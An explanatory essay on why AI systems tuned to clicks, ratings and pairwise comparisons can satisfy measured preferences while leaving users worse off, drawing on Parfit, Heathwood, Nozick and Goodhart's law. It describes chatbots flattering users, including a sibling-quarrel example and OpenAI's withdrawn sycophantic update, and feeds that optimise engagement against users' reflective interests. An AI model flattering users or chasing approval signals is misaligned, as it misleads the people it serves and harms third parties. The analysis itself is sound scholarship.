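# When AI systems satisfy measured preferences and leave people worse off

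## What do AI systems measure, and what is wellbeing?

Companies tune many AI systems to signals of what people prefer. They order social media feeds by predicted clicks and viewing time, and train chatbots partly on thumbs-up ratings and on people's choices between two answers. A system can improve on these signals while its users end up no better off, or worse off. The problem is worst when people cannot check an answer right away, as they can with code. People now ask chatbots many such questions, including ones about relationships, hard decisions and long-term plans.

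Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister over who should look after their father. One evening he describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which offers two answers side by side. One tells him that his sister is exploiting him and drafts a firm message to her. The other sympathises, then asks what his sister's week looks like and whether she knows that he feels alone with the work. He picks the answer that takes his side, gives it a thumbs-up, sends the message, and comes back the next evening for help with her reply. A month later, he and his sister speak only through their father. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found similar cases, in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

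### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) defines revealed preferences as those that best explain a user's actual behaviour, but behaviour usually has several explanations. The brother's return on the second evening fits equally well whether he found the advice good or had made things worse and needed help repairing them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes the general problem, which computer scientists call degeneracy. At any moment, a large set of goals would make the observed behaviour the best choice, so an observer has to add assumptions about human rationality before inferring much. People also reveal preferences only about choices they face, so their behaviour holds little information about rare situations such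 as emergencies, which may be the ones that matter most.

A stated preference is one that a person reports in a rating, a survey answer or an instruction. In principle, a report can be as precise as the person likes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested this in an online experiment with incentives. Participants made choices and also wrote prompts to guide an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Some prompts could be as informative as the choices, but participants struggled to write them. A thumbs-up is much less precise than a prompt. The brother's may express approval of the advice, approval of the draft's wording, or relief that someone agrees with him. A choice between two answers also counts here as a stated preference, since the person reports which one is better. Some writers, however, use "revealed preferences" for everything that developers learn from human choices.

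A reflective preference is what a person endorses after informed thought, including wishes about his own wants. The brother may want to hear that he is right and also wish that he cared less about being right. Gabriel's nearest equivalent is the informed preference, which is what I would want the system to do if I were rational and informed. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that, in new contexts, preferences form during reflection rather than already existing behind a person's clicks and ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as measurable proxies for values but should not themselves be the target. If so, the brother probably has no settled reflective preference at eleven in the evening, and the question about his sister's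 week would have helped him form one. This makes reflective preferences hard to measure, and it means that whoever leads the reflection, including a chatbot, can influence the result.

### Five layers of success

One can judge the answer that took the brother's side at five layers, and the verdicts differ.

| Layer | What happened in the quarrel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | He sends the draft and returns the next evening | Success |
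| Immediate rating | He prefers the answer to its rival and gives it a thumbs-up | Success |
| Reflective endorsement | A month on, he wishes he had written his own message | Failure |
| His life over time | He has lost an easy relationship with his sister and carries more of the work alone | Failure |
| Effects on others | The sister is hurt and the father has become a go-between | Failure |

The chatbot's developer can routinely record behaviour and immediate ratings. To learn about the rest, someone would have to ask the brother weeks later, or his sister, who never opened the app. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer a chatbot mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, and that the current objective mostly fails to capture effects on other people.

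Reflective endorsement can mislead, as the other signals in the table can. The brother might persuade himself that the breach was overdue while he and his sister still miss each other. Agreement also doesn't always leave the user worse off. Sometimes a sister really is exploiting her brother, and an answer that says so is then better at every layer.

### How preference signals enter deployed systems

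Developers of a chatbot start from a model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it on ideal responses that people or existing models have written, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Preferences enter after that, in a procedure that researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two candidate answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From a large number of such comparisons the developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people will prefer. In its usual form, the reward model gives every answer a score r and treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

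P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that three in four raters prefer the answer that sides with the brother. Training then pushes its score about 1.1 points above the other answer's, because a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The scores reflect which answer raters would prefer on the spot. They reflect what happens over the following month only to the extent that raters foresaw it and let it guide their choice.

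In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers seldom rely on one score. OpenAI combines several reward signals, weighted differently, that measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written specification, and liked by users. In April 2025 it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A signal like this can turn the brother's rating into training data.

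Human approval is therefore only part of what shapes current chatbots. Sharma and colleagues note that training after the first, text-continuing stage now uses much more than human feedback. It often includes synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates from a written specification or "constitution". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to construct many kinds of training data. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that even the comparisons may come from language models instead of people. A specification can discourage a model from seeking approval, for instance by telling it not to flatter. But Sharma and colleagues add that human feedback still plays a central role, and that most preference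 datasets capture short-term preferences. OpenAI's own specification discouraged sycophancy (unjustified agreement with a user or endorsement of his proposals) when the company released a markedly sycophantic model.

Feeds use preference signals more directly, since the ranking itself is a prediction of behaviour. The social platform X documents how its main feed works. The system collects posts from accounts that a user follows and from the rest of the platform, a model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the system ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

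score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

PPC Land, a trade news site, counted 15 kinds of action in the code that X published in January 2026. Eleven are signs of interest, including likes, replies, clicks, shares and time spent on a post. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking the author, and reporting. The formula therefore includes some signs of what users dislike, and how much they count depends on their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute analyzed an earlier formula, from when the platform was called Twitter, and found a high weight on predicted negative feedback. It called this good news for users, who can teach the feed what they do not want. It also noted that platforms change their weights frequently. A post still gains from the attention of a user who reads it to the end with mounting anger but does not hide or report it.

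Companies also use preference signals to decide which version of a product to release. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results with those of the existing version. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The April 2025 update did well on these measures. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Within days it withdrew the update and conceded that its tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The mistake lay in the decision to release the update as well as in the training, because the company gave the preference data more weight than its testers' judgement.

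### Three families of theory about wellbeing

In philosophy, wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this from moral value. A donation to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the donor. For the same reason, the sister's hurt is separate from how well the brother's own life goes. One can assess wellbeing at a particular time or across a whole life, and a life that goes well overall can include very bad months. Most philosophers divide theories of wellbeing as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

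Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on how long it lasts and how intense it is. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of a lower pleasure. A hedonist counts the brother's moment of vindication as a real gain, but also counts the weeks of strain that follow. A thumbs-up reflects at most how he felt in the first few minutes. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing the view because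 of this one thought experiment.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. The simplest version counts only present desires. Comprehensive versions consider desires over the whole life, and some give priority to desires about the life's overall shape. Informed versions consider what the person would desire if he knew all the relevant facts. The view owes its influence largely to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. An AI developer who treats clicks or comparisons as evidence of benefit makes a similar assumption, usually without appealing to the theory. But desire theories require that the desired thing actually happen. If the brother wants a fair division of the work, a message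 that makes him feel he has secured one does not fulfil that desire. Desire theories also face the objection that people can desire what is bad for them.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or desire. Gabriel, who finds such many-sided accounts the most widespread, mentions physical health and security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. On such a list, the brother is worse off in two ways, because his relationship with his sister suffers and he comes away with a less accurate view of what she did. Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some defenders answer with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if he also enjoys or wants them. Others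 put autonomy on the list. A theory of what is good for someone also does not by itself license anyone to impose it on him, so even if the brother chose badly, it does not follow that the chatbot should have overruled him.

Philosophers dispute this classification, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one. In many cases the dispute matters little. The quarrel can count as bad for the brother under all three families of theory, though for different reasons. The theories differ more in the case of a man who spends contented evenings with a companion chatbot and no longer sees friends whom he does not miss. A hedonist or a desire theorist may find nothing wrong, while most objective-list theorists will find a serious loss. Anyone who reports that a chatbot lowered wellbeing in such a case has taken a side in this disagreement, even if they don't say so.

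### Worse off than what?

If the brother's life goes worse after he takes the advice, comparing it with his life a month earlier would not show that the chatbot was to blame. People ask for advice about a quarrel when it is already bad, and the quarrel might have improved or worsened without any advice. A claim of lower wellbeing therefore needs a baseline, which is the alternative that the person's life is compared with. Two baselines are especially useful. One is no system, where the brother sleeps on it or rings a friend. The other is the same system with different tuning, in this case a chatbot that gives the answer with the question about his sister's week.

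Write W(actual) for how well his life goes with the chatbot as it is, W(none) for how well it would have gone without one, and W(retuned) for how well it would have gone with the differently tuned version. Then:

- no benefit means that W(actual) is about equal to W(none);
- a benefit forgone means that W(retuned) is greater than W(actual);
- harm means that W(actual) is less than W(none).

These findings can overlap. If the brother would have been at 5 out of 10 without the chatbot, is at 6 with it and would have reached 7 with the retuned version, then the chatbot has helped him, but he has also missed out on a benefit. If he is at 4 with it, it has harmed him. The baseline of no system is the harder one to define, because he would always be doing something else instead. The same agreeable chatbot may be harmful compared with a patient friend but helpful compared with an evening of brooding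 alone.

The design of a study limits which of these findings it can support. An experiment that compares a flattering chatbot with a candid one can show that users missed out on a benefit, but it can't show harm unless some participants go without a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that users readily take personal advice from chatbots and that their wellbeing does not improve as a result, which is a finding of no benefit, not of harm. They also cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the system. This is closer to evidence of harm, but a change in someone's intentions is not yet a damaged relationship, and whether the result counts as harm or a missed benefit depends on what the comparison group used. The regretful users in the study of Claude conversations are evidence about reflective endorsement,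 but nobody knows how messages they wrote themselves would have been received.

Judging whether other people are worse off also requires a baseline. The sister gets none of the chatbot's convenience or comfort, so an answer that leaves the brother slightly better off than no answer can still harm her.

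## Can a person get what they prefer and be worse off?

Anyone who treats clicks, ratings or comparisons as a sign of benefit relies on an argument that developers seldom write out:

1. People's choices reveal their preferences.
2. Satisfying a person's preferences makes that person better off.
3. So a system that wins more of people's choices makes them better off.

The conclusion follows only if both premises hold and the system does not change people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* finds the same reasoning in research on recommender systems, where many papers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

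The argument has strong practical and philosophical support. People usually know more about their own tastes and plans than an engineer does, and a developer who defers to their choices avoids deciding for them how to live. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if the things that are good for a person could fail to engage him at all. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood considers this the most important reason for tying wellbeing to desire.

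### From choices to preferences

Economists often use a single ranking of outcomes to predict a person's choices, describe their interests and measure their welfare. Amartya Sen objected in "Rational Fools" (1977) that one ranking cannot do all of this. He wrote that someone who saw no difference between these things "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

A person can choose something that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative, for instance because she thinks it right. Sen called this commitment and distinguished it from sympathy, in which someone else's suffering makes her own life worse and she acts to relieve it. He told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have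 taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies, "Then you have what you wanted." But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, so his choice would not have shown which apple was better for him. Similarly, a rater comparing chatbot answers may pick the more cautious one because she thinks a company ought to give it, even though the other would have helped her more.

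An economist can reply that "preference" means whatever a person chooses after considering everything, including manners. This defends the first premise but weakens the second, because if the polite boy prefers the small apple by definition, getting it need not be good for him. Heathwood quotes a 1971 textbook by D. M. Winch that links preference to welfare by stipulating that a person is better off if he is in a position that he chose.

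People also make mistakes when they choose, and researchers allow for this with models of noisy choice. In the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice c depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The number β says how reliably people choose what they prefer. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the usual formula for training a reward model. For two answers A and B whose utilities are known, it can be rearranged to

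β × (U(A) − U(B)) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

If three in four people choose A, the reward model puts A about 1.1 ahead of B, as in the quarrel. The same choices also fit β = 0.1 with A ahead by 11, or β = −1 with B ahead by 1.1, which would mean that people tend to choose what they like less. Nobody thinks people are generally like this, but the choices alone cannot rule it out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that favouring simpler models of human decisions does not rule it out either.

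Errors that all point the same way are the more realistic worry. The wording of a question, or a number that people happened to see first, can shift many people's choices in one direction. A model designed to handle only random errors will treat the shift as a preference.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that a person may have no complete ranking of options for their choices to reveal. Suppose a woman wants feedback on her business plan to be both honest and kind, but has never decided how much honesty she would give up for kindness. If an app shows her a blunt answer and a gentle one, she will pick one, and the reward model will put a number on a trade-off she never settled. The paper concludes that developers should learn reward functions only for narrow tasks, in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

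### From preferences to wellbeing

Even if a developer knew exactly what a person prefers, the second premise would still need a defence. The simplest desire theory, as Heathwood (2014) describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, provides one because it holds that getting what we want is good for us in itself. Most desire theorists add that stronger desires matter more. One can then measure how well a life goes by adding up the strengths of the person's fulfilled desires and subtracting the strengths of the unfulfilled ones.

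In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) calls theories of this kind summative and gives a counterexample in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all the supplies you need. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You would rather not be an addict, but you don't feel very strongly about it. Suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 9 and your wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 2. Satisfying the first and frustrating the second adds 7 to your total each day, or more than 25,000 over ten years. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has done you a great favour, which is hard to believe.

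An app that creates an urge to check it and then satisfies that urge works similarly. The comparison is not exact, because real apps may be enjoyable and they take up time. But a company that measured success by counting visits would rank someone like Parfit's addict among its best customers.

False beliefs can also lead people to prefer what is worse for them. A man who thinks that antibiotics cure colds, for example, may prefer the chatbot that tells him how to get some. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, consider this obvious and conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction. A desire theorist can answer that the man really wants to get well and wants the antibiotics only as a means. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires for things that a person wants for their own sake. Heathwood doubts this restriction, because a father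 may long to see top marks on his son's school report only for what they lead to, yet seeing them still seems good for him.

The answer also depends on whether a desire has to come true or only seem to. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for an honest opinion of her manuscript. It praises the book, and she never finds out that it praises nearly everything. Parfit distinguishes two theories that differ on whether she is worse off. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of a person's life that she can detect by introspection, so the deception doesn't make her worse off as long as she doesn't notice it. The Success Theory counts all her preferences about her own life, so if she strongly wants not to be deceived, she is worse off even if she believes she got what she asked for.

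*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes an extreme case. Someone plugged into the machine for life would believe she had written her great novel, rate the machine very highly, and never ask to leave. A desire theorist need not call her well off, since she wanted to write a novel and has not written one. But her rating would reflect only her feeling of success. Someone who knows all this and still wants to plug in is a harder case for a desire theorist, who has little ground for calling that choice a mistake.

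*Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* summarises two more powerful devices that Nozick went on to imagine. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine would also bring about the right effects in the world. Nozick thought we would still refuse to use them, because we want to live our lives ourselves. His claim is an intuition, not a survey result, but a system that worked perfectly could still cause the loss he describes. For example, a man who wants to reconcile with a friend may care that the apology is his own as well as that the friend accepts it.

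The examples so far take a person's desires as given. Jon Elster asked where desires come from in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available without the person intending it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women she met in a poor area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme raised awareness of such conditions, they had apparently felt no anger about them. People who have stopped hoping for much are easy to satisfy, so a measure of satisfaction can make them look well off.

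A lonely man who no longer expects visitors may give a companion chatbot top marks for the same reason. The chatbot may really comfort him and leave him better off than he would be without it, but his rating can't show that he has the company he needs. People can also adjust their preferences without being fooled, as when a woman loses her sight and comes to love radio plays. Elster's distinction depends on how the preference arose, and a log of choices seldom includes that history.

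### Which desires should count?

Desire theorists have several ways to narrow the second premise. The most common is to count only informed desires. Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, considered the view that a man's good is what he would want if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of everything he could do. This view handles the antibiotics case, and it may handle Nussbaum's too, since the women's attitudes changed once they learned more.

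But a person can know all the facts and still want something bizarre. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Suppose the man knows that he could make great advances in mathematics and still prefers counting grass. On the informed version, counting grass could be the best life for him, and a life of undetected cruelty could be the best life for someone who wanted that most. Sidgwick gave up the view for this reason and required that a person's desires also be in harmony with reason. That requirement brings back the judgements about which desires are good that desire theorists had hoped to avoid.

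Information can also change a person too much. Reading a detective novel might be good for someone tonight, but if she knew every fact about it, she would have no wish to read it. Railton's version avoids this by asking what a fully informed self would want the actual, uninformed self to want. But nobody can observe the informed self, so a developer would have to predict what she would say, and that prediction would depend heavily on the developer's own view of which facts matter.

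Another approach considers people's desires about their own desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and who wants the second desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea suggests a rule that, in judging wellbeing, we should ignore any desire a person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this rule fails. A man in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop. He would prefer not to have that desire, since he has it only because he is in pain. The rule then implies, absurdly, that his pain is not bad for him.

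Asking which desires a person wants to act on would only partly repair the rule. It distinguishes the man in pain, who is glad to act on his desire for relief, from the unwilling addict, who is not glad to act on his craving. But desires about which desires to act on can have bad origins too. A woman whose parents taught her that rest is laziness may wish that she never acted on her desire to rest, but it would be odd to conclude that rest does her no good.

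Parfit favors counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and after the injection you would prefer to be cured. You took the morning cravings into account when you formed those preferences, so the theory does not count them again. Parfit applies the same view to a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. The endless life's small daily satisfactions would eventually add up to more than the fifty years contain, but he would still prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be the better life.

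Heathwood objects that people's overall preferences are not always about their own good. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill you instead. You pull the lever because you think five lives matter more than one. You got the outcome you most preferred, but it wasn't the best one for you. A summative theory can explain why, since you lose the desires you would have satisfied later. But adding up satisfied desires also implies that Parfit's addict is better off. Desire theorists who avoid one of these problems tend to face the other.

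Heathwood's own solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, so the option he chooses is by definition the one he wants most. In the other sense, he wants what genuinely attracts him, and he looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing. In his example, you crave the last slice of a shared pizza but tell your friend that you couldn't eat another bite. You most wanted your friend to have it in the behavioural sense, but you were genuinely attracted to eating it yourself, so you made a small sacrifice, as common sense would agree.

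By this distinction, Parfit's addict gains nothing if he takes the drug each morning without any enthusiasm, like a man whose hand reaches out to turn on every radio he sees. He does benefit if the drug appeals to him every time, even if he wishes he were not addicted. Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits in this second case. Parfit's example excludes illness, expense and neglected duties, so it is closer to giving someone a new hobby than to real addiction. Many readers will still find Heathwood's conclusion too generous, particularly if they give weight to the addict's own wish to be cured. If Heathwood is right, a person could also benefit from a feed that he enjoys but wishes he would stop reading, provided that he really loses nothing else by reading it.

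Heathwood's view weakens the argument from preference to welfare more than its generosity suggests. Clicks and choices are evidence of behavioural desire, which on his view does not matter in itself. Genuine attraction does matter, but he grants that it is harder to measure because choices "can float free" of it. His view also allows a good decision to make someone's month worse. A smoker who resists constant cravings for a month always does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but he is miserable that month and benefits only later. Someone who cuts down on an app might similarly look worse off for a while.

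### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson propose that economists stop defining welfare as preference satisfaction. Preferences might still be useful evidence of welfare, just as the mercury in a thermometer is useful evidence of heat without being heat. On their account, the evidence is good when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. The polite boy is not concerned with his own interests, and the man who wants antibiotics for his cold misjudges what will serve his.

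One can state the strength of this evidence exactly. Let A be the more agreeable of two answers. A user's choice of A is evidence that A is better for her to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

P(she chooses A, if A is better for her) / P(she chooses A, if A is worse for her)

Suppose a programmer runs both pieces of code before choosing, and picks A nine times in ten when it is better and one time in ten when it is worse. The ratio of those two rates is 9, so each choice is strong evidence about which code is better. Suppose also that people who ask about their relationships choose the agreeable answer three times in four, whether or not it is better for them. The ratio is then 1, and we could not learn from even a million such choices which answer helps. If people choose the agreeable answer more often when it is worse for them, the ratio falls below 1, and being chosen is evidence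 that an answer is worse. These numbers are invented, but the ratio explains why the same method can work well for code and badly for advice about a family quarrel.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this defence of welfare economics is incomplete because its defenders still need to show that preferences are reliable evidence. A developer who wants to check preferences needs independent evidence of how people's lives are going, just as someone checking a thermometer needs another way to tell how hot things are. This requires some idea of what wellbeing includes, though not a complete theory. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that lasting pain and an unwanted breach with one's family are bad for a person. Other philosophers reject the evidential view altogether. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction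 Theories of Welfare*, for example, defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

Where Hausman and McPherson's conditions fail, Hausman (2012) says in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, there is little reason to satisfy preferences, although he grants that rights and justice also matter to policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that, because a person's preferences change over time and conflict across situations, a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Preferences could still inform those standards.

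A person's later contentment is also weaker evidence than it seems that they chose well. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he wouldn't have regretted the party either. If lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit instead compares how strongly he would have favoured each evening if he had chosen it. If he would have been mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play was better. Similarly, users can be happy with a chatbot's advice and still have missed a large benefit, because they never find out how glad the other advice would have made them.

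### Choosing, enjoying, wanting and liking

Psychologists have found gaps between what people choose and what they enjoy. In "Back to Bentham?" (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, which is closer to what Bentham meant. The three researchers proposed measuring experienced utility from moment to moment and combining the results over time.

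An experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993 shows how people can prefer an option that leaves them worse off. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, so an algorithm that learned from their choices would have given them more pain. They seem to have remembered the longer trial by its worst moment and its milder ending, and to have given little weight to how long it lasted.

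If wellbeing is the sum of how each moment feels, this result is a direct counterexample to the argument from preference to welfare. People who care about their memories may disagree and think a better ending is worth something. The experiment also involved only about a minute of discomfort, so it can't show how often people misjudge advice that affects them for months. But people may have a general tendency to overestimate how good the results of their choices will feel. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, start from psychologists' reports that people routinely do this, and argue that evolution may have favoured the error as a way of steering choices over time. If so, experience alone may not correct it.

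The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a related gap in rats, between wanting something and liking it. Researchers had long thought of dopamine as a source of pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in part of the brains of some rats, and the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by tube. But when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before, a sign that they still liked the taste. Conversely, electrically stimulating another part of the brain made rats eat more without any extra signs of enjoyment. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge used the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so cravings grow even when the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

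"Wanting" here means a pull that a cue, such as the sight of a syringe, can trigger, and that a person may feel without any considered wish to act. Some formal models of how people use feeds similarly divide the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. Experiments on rats show that an animal can pursue something harder without enjoying it more, so rising use is not enough to establish rising pleasure. The experiments do not show that notifications work like drugs.

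It is unclear where Berridge's wanting falls in Heathwood's scheme. Heathwood mentions Railton's suggestion that desire has two aspects, a positive attraction and a striving to get something. Striving without attraction would be merely behavioural, like the joyless addict's routine. But a craving can feel like enthusiasm until the person gets what he craves. A desire theorist who follows Heathwood would need to ask people about their experience as well as watch what they do.

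### What each theory implies about the quarrel

The man who quarrelled with his sister chose the answer that took his side, and a month later they spoke only through their father. Suppose the other answer would have led him to ring her and agree on a fairer arrangement. How much worse off is he on each theory?

A Preference-Hedonist would weigh the man's evenings of vindication against his weeks of strain, as any hedonist would. If the chatbot also gave him a false picture of his sister, on this view that isn't bad for him until it affects how he feels. On the Success Theory, it is bad for him immediately if he wants to understand her correctly.

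The summative desire theory implies that a longer quarrel, with prompt help from the chatbot, could make up for the breach with his sister, which seems wrong. Each angry reply from her gives him a strong new desire for help with his answer, and the chatbot satisfies it the same evening. Each satisfied desire adds to the total, like the addict's morning injection. His frustrated wishes for a fair division of the work and an easy relationship count against this total, but whether they outweigh it depends on how strong they are and how long the quarrel lasts. A theorist who counts only global preferences avoids this result. If he would prefer, looking at this part of his life as a whole, to be on good terms with his sister, then he is worse off however many drafts he asked for.

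On the informed version, the verdict depends on what his sister's week was like. If she was caring for a sick child and he would have dropped the complaint had he known, the message went against what he would have wanted. If she really was exploiting him, he might have sent it anyway. Heathwood would count hearing that he was right as a real benefit, because it appealed to him, and losing his sister's company as a real loss, because that appealed to him too. Heathwood would not count sending the draft as a benefit in itself if he did it with a sinking heart.

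Objective-list theorists count his damaged relationship with his sister as a loss whether or not he minds. On the hybrid view, which Parfit also describes, it is a loss as long as he wants her back. Someone who treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person can leave this dispute open and still say that his thumbs-up was weak evidence, because he was angry and had heard only his own side.

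He may also adapt. Suppose that a year later he says he and his sister were never close and he doesn't miss her. His case then resembles that of the man with the companion chatbot who no longer misses his friends, and a desire theorist may find nothing wrong. But Parfit's comparison of the two evenings also applies here. If the brother is mildly content without her but would have been very glad to have her back, he has missed the better life even on a desire theory.

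## How can better optimisation lower wellbeing?

Even if people's choices are imperfect evidence of what is good for them, a system that people choose more often will often do more good on the whole. But a signal that is informative about today's product can stop being informative once a company selects for it. This is Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give in its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

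Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but count steps. Among people going about their usual lives, those who take more steps may well be fitter. But if an insurer starts paying customers by the step, some will raise their counts without walking more, for example by attaching the counter to a dog. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the point formally: a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that whatever maximises the proxy also maximises the target.

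Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't always hold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. Suppose a reward model scores a million answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus some error. The top-scoring answer is probably excellent if huge errors are much rarer than excellent answers, but if a few errors are enormous, its score is probably due to one of them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the score becomes less informative near the top but the goal still reaches its maximum.

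Explaining why a higher score might leave people worse off also requires a model of the people. In the two models below, their preferences stay fixed, so the harm can't come from a system changing what they want.

### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. It can't observe happiness, so it maximises session length, assuming that people stay longer when they get more out of a visit. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

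Consider a woman who opens a video app after dinner. Kleinberg and colleagues divide her into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treat the reflective part's preferences as her real ones. Four numbers describe her evening:

- v is the average value to her of a video that she still wants to see.
- W is what she would have got from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each video, that she still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
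- p is the probability that a video hooks her impulsive part, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness.

While she wants more, she gains v − W per video. After each one there is a probability of 1 − q that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. She would then like to leave, but she can do so only when a video fails to hook her. She watches at least one unwanted video with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. On average that makes p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), unwanted videos. She gets nothing from them and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

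expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

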